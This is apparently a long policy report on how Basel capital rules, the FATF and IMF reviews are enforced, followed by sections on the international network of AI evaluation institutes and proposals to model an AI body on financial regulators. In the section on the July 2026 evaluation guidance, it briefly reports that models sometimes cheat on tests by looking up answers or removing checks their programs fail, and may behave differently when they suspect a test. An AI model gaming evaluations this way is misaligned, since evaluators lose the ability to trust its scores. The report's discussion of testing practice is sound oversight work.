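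Suppose a bank in Frankfurt has risk-weighted assets of €50 billion according to its models and €100 billion according to the standardized methods. In 2026 the floor is 55%, so the bank must count €55 billion, and the 8% minimum requires €4.4 billion of capital instead of €4 billion. In 2030 it will have to count €72.5 billion and hold €5.8 billion. The bank reports both calculations to its supervisor every quarter. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area and can demand corrections, require more capital or restrict dividends.

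In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies write capital rules under powers Congress has already given them. They publish a proposal, collect comments and vote on a final text. As the legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner (2023) told a House committee, regulators had described their earlier rules as implementing Basel III, but their authority came from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed in response to the financial crisis.

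The American agencies proposed their version of the 2017 package in March 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the largest banks would calculate their capital requirements by a single method, and the advanced approaches, under which they model the risk of their own loans, would disappear. A floor would then have few model-based reductions left to limit. The American proposal is in this respect stricter than the European law, which a reviewer would miss by checking only whether each country had copied the floor.

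### Regulators who can make the rule themselves

Standards take effect fastest where the officials who agree to them can also write the national rule. The American agencies put the 1988 Basel accord into force within about a year, without a new law. In the EU, the law implementing the 2017 package took nearly three years to pass after the Commission had drafted it.

But political opposition can block a regulator even when it has the legal power to act. In 2023 the American agencies proposed a first version of the 2017 package, which they estimated would raise common equity requirements for the affected banks by 16%. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), the proposal differed significantly from the Basel text and failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it. A revised plan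 in 2024 would have reduced the increase to 9% for the largest banks, but it did not take effect either.

The Basel standards are minimums, so the agencies were free to set stricter rules. But they could not tell critics that the international agreement required what they had added.

### Investors and rating agencies

Lenders can also put pressure on a country by charging its banks more to borrow. In the second half of the 1990s, Japanese banks paid more than their American and European rivals to borrow dollars, and the gap peaked at around a percentage point. Most of them were reporting capital ratios above 8%, but lenders suspected that they had not admitted the full losses on their property loans.

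The "Japan premium" shows that markets can punish weak banks but do not reliably enforce a standard. Lenders charged it because they doubted Japanese banks' accounts, and a higher official capital ratio would not have settled those doubts. Rating agencies have a similar reason to look beyond the official ratio, and Standard & Poor's calculates its own using its own risk weights. Investors may therefore not penalize a country that relaxes a detailed Basel rule if they still consider its banks sound.

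*Compliance and International Soft Law* (Ho, 2002), the main statistical study of why countries adopted the 1988 accord, compared 107 countries to see which economic and institutional features were associated with implementation. Market forces explained only some of the differences, which fits the idea that governments follow soft law to protect their reputation. Democratic countries were more likely to implement the accord, and this effect was one of the strongest and most consistent. There was also some evidence that corruption and divided government went with less implementation.

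Ho also tested whether governments learn from their own banking crises and then adopt stricter rules. Countries that had been through a crisis were less likely to implement the accord, according to the study's summary at Stanford. A possible reason is that a crisis leaves banks short of capital just when the accord would require them to hold more.

The result for democracy is harder to interpret. Elected governments may take written commitments more seriously because courts, opposition parties and the press can hold them to their word. But democracies also tend to share other traits, such as better-staffed regulators, and a comparison between countries cannot fully separate the effects of those traits from the effect of democracy.

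Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, disputes the market explanation more directly with evidence from South Korea and Taiwan, which had no part in writing the accord. These two cases weaken the claim that market pressure must be at work wherever a country adopts a standard that nobody forced on it, though they cannot overturn a pattern across a hundred countries. Quillin offers a simpler motive, that regulators around the world wanted to be seen enforcing the Basel rule.

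### Permission to enter the American market

A host country can refuse to let in a foreign bank that is poorly supervised at home. In 1987 the United States and Britain had only implied that they would apply their own standard to foreign banks. In December 1991, five months after regulators closed BCCI, Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which requires a foreign bank to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening a branch. The Federal Reserve must normally find that the bank's home authority supervises the whole group, including its foreign offices. It can also close an existing branch if the home supervision falls short.

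No bank from mainland China obtained a new American branch under the act until November 2007, when the Federal Reserve let China Merchants Bank open one in New York. The Federal Reserve had not found that China met the full standard, so it relied on a later amendment that allows approval if the home supervisor is actively working towards consolidated supervision. In May 2012 it found for the first time that a Chinese bank, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, met the full standard, which allowed that bank to buy control of a small American one.

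China had other reasons to improve its bank supervision in these years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the American law caused. The law also works only on countries whose banks want to do business in the United States. One country's regulator makes the decision, and it can be stricter with banks from some countries than with others. The regulator judges the overall quality of supervision, so a country could pass without following every Basel rule.

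### Assessments by the IMF and World Bank

IMF and World Bank assessments influence even countries whose banks do not seek to expand abroad. Assessors compare a country's supervision with the Committee's core principles, which cover matters such as a supervisor's legal powers and whether it intervenes early enough. They do not usually check each line of the country's capital rule. The Committee wrote the principles with supervisors from outside the G10 after the G7's finance ministers asked in 1996 for effective supervision in all important financial centres. According to the BIS, there were 25 principles in 1997, and the latest revision, in April 2024, has 29.

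A government that borrows from the IMF may have to carry out the recommendations as a condition of the loan. For other governments, the reviews were voluntary until 2010, when the IMF made part of them compulsory for 25 countries and territories with important financial sectors. That part covers the main risks to the financial system and the authorities' ability to deal with them. A country must undergo the review but does not have to act on the findings.

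The assessors can also be wrong. In 2006 the IMF gave Ireland good marks for supervision and judged the outlook for its financial system positive, though it noted the risk from rapid property lending. Four years later the cost of rescuing its banks forced Ireland to ask for an international loan. Investors could learn little from the marks for supervision about what the banks were lending against.

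In *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* (2004), a study of East Asia, the political scientist Andrew Walter doubted that the IMF and the World Bank had a strong interest in exposing how far countries there failed to comply. Both institutions had promoted the standards after the Asian crisis and needed the governments' cooperation for further reviews. A harsh public report could also embarrass the assessors as well as the country.

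### Grades for the Committee's own members

In the Basel Committee's assessment programme, which began in 2012, a team of officials from other members compares a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, one part at a time. Where the two differ, the team collects data from the jurisdiction's large banks to estimate how much the difference changes their capital ratios. It then discusses the findings with the authorities, who often correct small differences before the report is published. The report gives each part of the rules, and the rules as a whole, one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

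The reports on the EU and the United States came out in December 2014.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |
| Weakest parts | Capital against derivatives (non-compliant); banks' own models for loans (materially non-compliant) | Securitization and the standardized method for trading losses (both materially non-compliant) |
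| A main cause | Exemptions for derivatives with companies, pension funds and governments; a discount for loans to small firms | A ban by Congress on the use of credit ratings in federal rules |

The EU received its worst grade for its treatment of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. If a bank's counterparty in such a contract becomes less likely to pay, the contract loses value. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this loss, known as a credit valuation adjustment. European legislators had exempted contracts with most non-financial companies to keep them cheap for firms that use them to protect against changes in prices or interest rates.

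The EU disputed its overall grade, kept the exemption, and in 2019 extended the discount for small firms to larger loans. The American agencies could not remove the cause of their low grade for securitization, because Dodd-Frank required them to stop relying on credit ratings. Congress had passed that law after rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. In both places, the officials who sat in Basel had to answer for decisions that legislators had made.

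Other members responded more readily, and the BIS reports that many jurisdictions brought their rules closer to the standard during the 2012 to 2016 reviews. But the programme had no penalty for a bad grade, and the two largest markets could ignore one without losing access to anything.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has made the consequences of a bad assessment far more serious. The G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money (disguising where it came from), and it added terrorist financing to its work after September 2001. Like the Basel Committee, the FATF has no founding treaty, and its 40 Recommendations are not legally binding. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most other countries.

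A country reaches the FATF's public lists in several steps.

1. Assessors from other countries and international bodies check whether its laws meet the 40 Recommendations. They also rate how well its system works on 11 outcomes, such as whether courts convict launderers.
2. A poor result sends the country to a review group. In the round of assessments that began in 2014, one trigger was a low or moderate rating on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low.
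3. The country normally has a year to correct the worst problems.
4. If it makes too little progress, the FATF agrees an action plan with the government and names the country as a jurisdiction under increased monitoring. This is known as the grey list.
5. The FATF updates the list three times a year. A country leaves it after completing the plan and passing an inspection.

The FATF keeps a separate black list for the most serious cases. It asks all countries to check business with the listed jurisdictions more closely and, for the worst, to restrict it. In 2025 the list consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

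The FATF put South Africa, one of its members, on its grey list in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete. IOSCO's screening of signatories had mainly tested what a country's law allowed, but the FATF also required South Africa to show that it was using its laws, for example by investigating more complex laundering cases and identifying who really owned companies. South Africa left the list in October 2025.

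Most of the punishment for being grey-listed comes from private banks. A bank in London that handles payments from a grey-listed country risks a large fine at home if some of the money turns out to be criminal, so it asks more questions, charges more or drops the customer. The EU normally adds grey-listed countries to its own list of high-risk countries, and the law requires European banks to carry out stricter checks on business involving them. The FATF's listings thus take legal effect through its members' existing rules against money laundering.

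Two IMF economists, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated the effect of grey-listing in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, they found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Grey-listed countries often have other problems that drive investors away, such as corruption or political unrest. Kida and Paetzold used a statistical method that selects from many such factors and adjusts for them, but they could not rule out causes that their data did not record.

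Other studies found more limited effects. Collin, Cook and Soramäki's *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016) found that the number of bank-to-bank payments listed countries received fell by up to 10%, but the number they sent did not change. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciadaro (2017) found no clear stigma effect of an earlier FATF blacklist on bank flows to offshore centres. These studies cover different lists and types of financial flow, so they do not directly contradict the IMF estimate. They do suggest that its average hides large differences between countries.

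Governments act as if the lists matter. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to make the financing of terrorism a crime. But passing a law is the easiest part of an action plan, and it does not show how much criminal money the country stops.

The FATF's pressure is also uneven. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for letting companies hide their true owners, but the country has never been listed. Listing is a greater threat to a small economy that depends on foreign banks. The Basel Committee would have the same problem if it copied the lists, because the members with the most important departures from its standards are also the ones whose markets other countries need.

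### The final Basel III rules in late 2026

The Committee's revised starting date for the 2017 package was 1 January 2023. None of the three largest Western jurisdictions met it.

| | Most of the package | New rules for trading losses |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since January 2025 | Postponed twice, to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Postponed to January 2027 | January 2027, with the part on banks' own models a year later |
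| United States | Proposed in March 2026; not final on 1 December 2026 | Part of the same proposal |

The EU and Britain have both cited uncertainty about American plans as a reason for waiting. Neither wanted its banks to face higher requirements for trading while large Wall Street firms did not. Geithner had expected such rivalry to keep standards strict, but here it encouraged delay.

The American proposal included no date for the rules to take effect. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted that without a deadline, banks' risk managers would struggle to get money for the work. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected to finish the rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*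 (2026) reported that the target was the end of the year and that the rules would cut large banks' capital requirements by about 5%.

That cut does not come mainly from the Basel rules. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, a speech given a week before the proposal, Bowman (2026) expected those rules alone to raise the largest banks' requirements slightly, by about as much as in Britain, but expected a lower surcharge for globally important banks to more than offset the increase. The American surcharge had grown well above the international one, and Bowman wanted to narrow the gap. The United States can therefore lower its banks' capital requirements and still move towards the Basel standard in this area.

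Elsewhere the proposal departs from the Basel text. The Committee estimates operational risk by counting a bank's fee income and fee costs separately, while the American version would count only the difference between them for businesses such as credit cards. If a card business earns $10 billion in fees and spends $9 billion, the American method starts from $1 billion, which normally means a lower capital requirement. The agencies would also let banks use their own models more widely for trading. The new charge for credit valuation adjustments would apply mainly to dealings between large financial firms and would exempt dealings with businesses such as farms and manufacturers. In 2014 the Committee's assessors gave the EU their lowest grade for a similar exemption.

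American officials have become openly wary of international standard setters but have not withdrawn from them. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told bankers, "We should not outsource decision making for the United States to international bodies." The ABA Banking Journal reported that he wanted the United States to do its own analysis "from the ground up". Lawder and Schroeder, covering the same speech, wrote that he did not consider the Basel Committee's final standards the right starting point. His deputy, Michael Faulkender, credited the Basel accords with "important strides" but said the United States would "insist on some differences", according to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee have likewise asked the agencies to fit the rules to the American financial system.

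Bowman's language is more accommodating. In her March speech she said the proposals would bring the country closer to "fulfilling the U.S. commitment" of 2017. Although she serves under an administration that dislikes outside direction, she presented the commitment as a reason to act. Former regulators quoted in *US has got what it wanted from Basel, say former regulators* urged Washington to keep taking part in Basel. One of them, Randal Quarles, who once held Bowman's post, said the US interest had "essentially driven" Basel from the start. Other countries may find this argument for US membership less reassuring.

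The change is also visible at the G20, which the United States chaired in 2026. At a meeting that began on 31 August in Asheville, North Carolina, Bessent told executives that regulation after the crisis had squeezed small banks. Axios' *Bessent calls for less regulation to help small banks* (2026) reported that he wanted business leaders to comment while officials were still shaping policy. Lall traced large banks' influence on Basel II to similar early access.

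In the U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair’s Statement* (2026), ministers and governors asked standard setters to support innovation led by the private sector and to make their standards "well-calibrated and fit-for-purpose". They said only that they had shared updates on their Basel III rules, and set no date for finishing. They were firmer about money laundering and called on the FATF to make sure that countries with large markets in virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, apply its standards.

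The FSB (2025) had already warned the G20 of rising concern that "the impetus to implement reforms may be weakening". Its review of how it monitors members will recommend improvements, but closer monitoring would have revealed little about the American delay, which was public throughout.

The Basel Committee has continued to write standards. In October 2026 it finished new measures against window-dressing, in which a bank briefly shrinks its business at the end of the year to reduce its capital surcharge, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed in March to address the same problem by having banks report daily or monthly averages for some of the figures used to calculate the surcharge.

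## The international network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in November 2024 and published their first joint guidance in July 2026. The guidance is for outside testers and contains no promises by the members.

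### The first institutes and the Seoul statement

The British and American governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Until then, governments had mostly depended on developers to tell them what a new model could do. The institutes would employ their own specialists to test models, for example by checking whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon.

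Neither the British nor the American institute could order a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes published results from their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These tests followed an April 2024 agreement between the two governments, and the wider network had no part in them.

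On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed but did not join the network, while Kenya joined without signing. The institutes and their governments met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. They adopted a short mission statement on research, testing, common guidance and including countries at every stage of development. Governments and funders also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

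### Three joint tests

The members brought the results of a first joint test to San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They examined its general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it was given. Because all three could test the same model, any difference in their scores probably came from how they had run the test, so the exercise also checked the institutes' own methods.

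Singapore led a second exercise, with results in 2025, to test whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. They used ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The safeguards' strength varied by language and type of harm.

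People and a language model both graded the answers, and they sometimes disagreed. This made languages harder to compare, because an apparent weakness in one could come partly from the grader. Translation also mattered, since a prompt about fraud that sounds natural in English may make little sense in another language if a translator translates it word for word.

A third exercise in 2025 examined AI agents, which carry out a series of actions using tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on how to test agents and drew few conclusions about the models themselves. The published reports on the second and third exercises list participants from every member of the network except the United States.

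### New names in 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute, housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

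The network continued to meet under its old name, including in Vancouver, where the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said its work still built on the Seoul statement. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. There they dropped "safety" from the network's name and made Britain the Network Coordinator. The UK government announced this in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* and presented the new name as a response to the pace of AI development. Dropping the word probably also made it easier for CAISI to stay, since the US government had already abandoned it.

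British and American officials describe the network's purpose differently. The UK government stressed public trust, which it expects will encourage people to use AI. NIST wrote that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for American interests. Neither aim prevents cooperation on how to run a test, but the two could conflict if members had to decide which models were too dangerous to release.

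### The consensus of February 2026

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of agreement and five open questions from the San Diego discussions, which the members published on 13 February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, and should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They also agreed that results should come with estimates of uncertainty and a summary that non-specialists can understand, and that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, which the second joint test had examined.

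Most scientists would accept these principles for any kind of measurement. The participants found it harder to agree on matters that would make the institutes' results directly comparable. They thought a standard template for reports could be useful but did not agree on how flexible it should be. They also left open how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities. A detailed description lets others check the work but could also help someone reproduce those abilities.

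Another open question was how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. A bank's customer service assistant, for example, might combine a model with the bank's instructions, a filter and access to account records. The model could pass every test by itself, and the assistant could still give one customer's balance to another.

### What the July 2026 guidance asks of evaluators

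Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, with companies and civil society organizations also present, and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organizations other than the developer that test a model, often for a government or business deciding whether to use it. *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, scores the answers.

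Evaluators should first define what they want to measure and then look for an existing test that measures it. If all the leading models score close to the maximum, evaluators can no longer use the test to distinguish between them. A score can also be misleading if the questions were in the model's training data, because the score may then reflect memory more than ability.

Much of the advice concerns elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. A model may fail a task only because the instructions were unclear. But if evaluators keep rewriting the instructions until the model does well on one set of questions, they will overstate how well it would do on new ones. The members therefore recommend trying out ideas on two to five questions, refining the instructions on 70 to 80% of them, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% unseen until the final run.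 For a test with 1,000 questions, this might mean 5 for trying out ideas, 745 for refinement and 250 for the reported score. The percentages are a starting point, and a very large test would need a smaller share for refinement.

Evaluators should also record the model version, the company running it, the settings and the scoring method. The same model can perform differently when offered by two companies, for instance because one runs a compressed version to save money. The number of attempts also affects the score. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20%. Another who allows five independent attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, will report about 67%. Without a record of the method, a reader could mistake this gap for a difference between models.

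When a language model does the grading, evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with those of people. They should also read transcripts of the test, because models sometimes get a high score by cheating, for example by looking up the answers online or removing a check that their program fails. Models may also behave differently when a prompt suggests a test. If a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, evaluators should report this alongside the score, though a model may also notice a test without mentioning it.

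The guidance leaves out some of the hardest subjects. According to the summary in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), it does not cover agents, deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every step, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

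The text only advises evaluators. The members do not commit to using the methods, requiring developers to use them, or accepting each other's results. They also set no date for reporting on whether anyone has followed the guidance. Much of the technical detail comes from members' earlier documents, mainly a CAISI draft on automated tests, but also work by the British institute and Singapore's media and technology regulator. Reusing them saved time and gave the members with the most technical experience considerable influence over the text.

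Some members published their own answers to the questions left over from February, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes those answers. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking which decision their results would inform, and to run small tests before large ones. Canada's institute favoured as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material, such as successful jailbreaks and questions about biological weapons. Singapore's discussed how to build realistic tests for whole systems. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists another post in the series, written by the safety unit of the EU's AI Office. Each post is a member's own work rather than an agreed position of the network. AISI said the members would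 next work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

### Members' budgets and legal powers

The ten members differ in size and in their place within government.

| Member | Body | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
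| European Union | Safety unit of the AI Office | European Commission |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Joins existing public bodies, with coordination from the prime minister's services |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute when it joined | Government representatives |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University |
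| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | A government-funded research institute |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renamed in 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department |

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. With more than 100 technical staff by 2025, the British institute could run demanding tests of its own, while a smaller member might have to rely on public tests or another member's findings.

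Most of these bodies cannot compel a developer to do anything. The British institute began without statutory powers and has depended on companies' agreement for access to unreleased models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, reports that CAISI in the United States likewise has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

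The EU's powers are much stronger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

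The EU could also give methods like those in the network's guidance more practical force. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The guidance notes that evaluations under the code must be reproducible and that their results must hold outside test conditions. A developer selling in Europe therefore has a legal reason to care how evaluators establish both. But the network's guidance is not part of the code, so a developer could meet the EU's requirements by other methods.

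### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on access to new models with advanced cybersecurity abilities (full text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers.

1. Agencies develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities and determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
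2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", subject to rules that protect its secrets.
4. The developer and the government can together choose the partners that will have early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

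For example, if a developer plans to give a model to a group of electricity companies on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The 30 days are counted back from that handover, even if the public release comes later. The order also provides that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

NIST has a secondary role in the arrangement. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the design and consult NIST through the Commerce Department. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. But classified tests under an intelligence agency would be hard to share with the network, and other members could not check how the NSA reached its decision.

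The administration finalized its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished a month later, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system despite the order's wording. Conner also thought it unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, which include many of the most capable in the world.

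The American centre became less stable that year. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. The centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. The administration had also renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

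Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political considerations or deference to the industry could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The end of publication is a more immediate problem for the network, because other members can no longer compare their results with those of the centre, whose methods they largely adopted.

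### Advice on structure, and what the members adopted

Before the San Francisco meeting, policy researchers outside government advised the members to give the network a firmer structure, including tiers of membership and a secretariat. Tiers would let institutes that have the staff and security to handle confidential models work closely together, while countries without these resources joined less sensitive projects. A secretariat would keep joint work going between meetings, even if one government lost interest.

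The network's documents present all ten members as equals, including Kenya, which joined without an institute of its own, but a few members do much of the technical work. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, and Singapore and Britain led the later ones. This informal division is flexible, but countries outside the leading group have no published route into it.

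The network has also announced no permanent staff of its own. As coordinator, Britain does some of what a secretariat would do. AISI took on the job of turning the San Diego discussions into detailed guidance, which appeared within eight months of that meeting. But British civil servants do this work, and their government can change their priorities or budget. AISI describes the role as Britain's for 2026, and the members have published no rule for choosing a successor.

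The network's nearest thing to a charter is its 2024 mission statement, which sets out aims but not how members make decisions or what they owe each other. The network has not published admission criteria either. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, and AISI said the network would meet at the AI summit India hosted in February 2026, yet India is not among the ten members.

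## Proposals to model an AI body on the financial standard setters

People began proposing an AI counterpart to the financial bodies in 2023, more than a year before the AI institutes first met as a network. Some wanted to copy the FSB's overview of a whole system, and others the FATF's penalties or Basel III's formulas. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies also made proposals. The Trump administration drafted an order similar to one of these proposals, but the order stalled.

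### A stability board for technology

In August 2023 Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) describes it as a counterpart to the FSB. National regulators and international standard setters would support the board, which would also work closely with large technology companies. Eurasia Group compared these companies to systemically important banks. The board would look for weaknesses that could let AI destabilize relations between states, and would coordinate the response if, for example, a terrorist group turned a model into a weapon.

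The board would be one of three new bodies. A UN panel would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. The United States, China and their largest technology companies would set up a regime like Cold War arms control, with checks on advanced chips and data centres. The board would assess and coordinate, much as the FSB does, but would have no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

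*Technoprudentialism* (2023), a companion paper from the consultancy Eurasia Group, says that bodies like the FSB operate largely above normal politics because everyone regards financial stability as too important to be subject to it. But national politics kept the FSB's predecessor weak in 1999 and later delayed the final Basel III rules. The FSB also coordinates authorities that already had power over banks. In 2023 hardly any country had an authority with similar power over AI developers, so the new board would have had little to coordinate.

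Microsoft was less interested in copying a particular institution and advised governments to ask which functions AI governance needs. Its introduction to *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies by outside experts, lists four: managing the most serious risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement, and widening access to AI. Microsoft cited the FSB as an example of the first, and both the FSB and the FATF as examples of the second. The collection includes a chapter by Christina Parajon Skinner on the BIS, the Basel Committee, the FSB and the FATF.

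Microsoft described three layers, in which industry standards come first and national regulation and international agreements build on them. It did not propose a new body with members and powers. The Basel Committee worked the other way round in 1988, when supervisors wrote the rule and banks had to follow it. Banks had much more influence over Basel II, and as a result many of them got lower capital requirements. Starting with industry standards would give AI companies, including Microsoft, a similar influence early on.

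### Which countries should write the standards

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compared three groups of countries that could set standards for advanced AI. She rated each group on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it would have.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
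|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul statement | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of the ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for explaining how models work |

ISO and IEC are private international organizations made up of national standards bodies. Their members have equal votes, but the organizations usually revise a standard only every five years and charge for access to most standards. Fort thought the three groups could work side by side, with the AI institutes taking part in all three to keep the standards consistent. The institutes suit this role because they employ technical specialists and represent governments.

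The first of Fort's groups resembles the Basel Committee of 1988, although she did not model her groups on the financial bodies. Twelve countries wrote the Committee's 1988 accord and about 100 adopted it, so a small group's standards can spread even if most countries had no say in them. The excluded countries still resented the arrangement when the Committee replaced the accord. Fort's ratings are her own judgements. None of her three groups would have power over developers, and she notes that such standards are voluntary until lawmakers refer to them in regulation.

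The institutes' network is closest to Fort's first group. Its July 2026 guidance covers measurement, a subject she thought would suit that group. The network's members have not agreed on safety thresholds.

### Penalties like those of the Financial Action Task Force

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes modelling an AI body on the FATF. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that AI companies are closer to banks, which compete across borders and cannot contain terrorist financing alone. She rejects the common comparison with nuclear arms control because states ran nuclear programmes at sites that others could identify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world.

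In Wagman's plan, governments first agree on broad norms for risks that already worry nearly everyone. They turn these norms into criteria about results, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Panels of experts from government and industry then assess both countries and companies. Those that meet the criteria gain trust and access to markets, while those that fail face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but thinks only a broader coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

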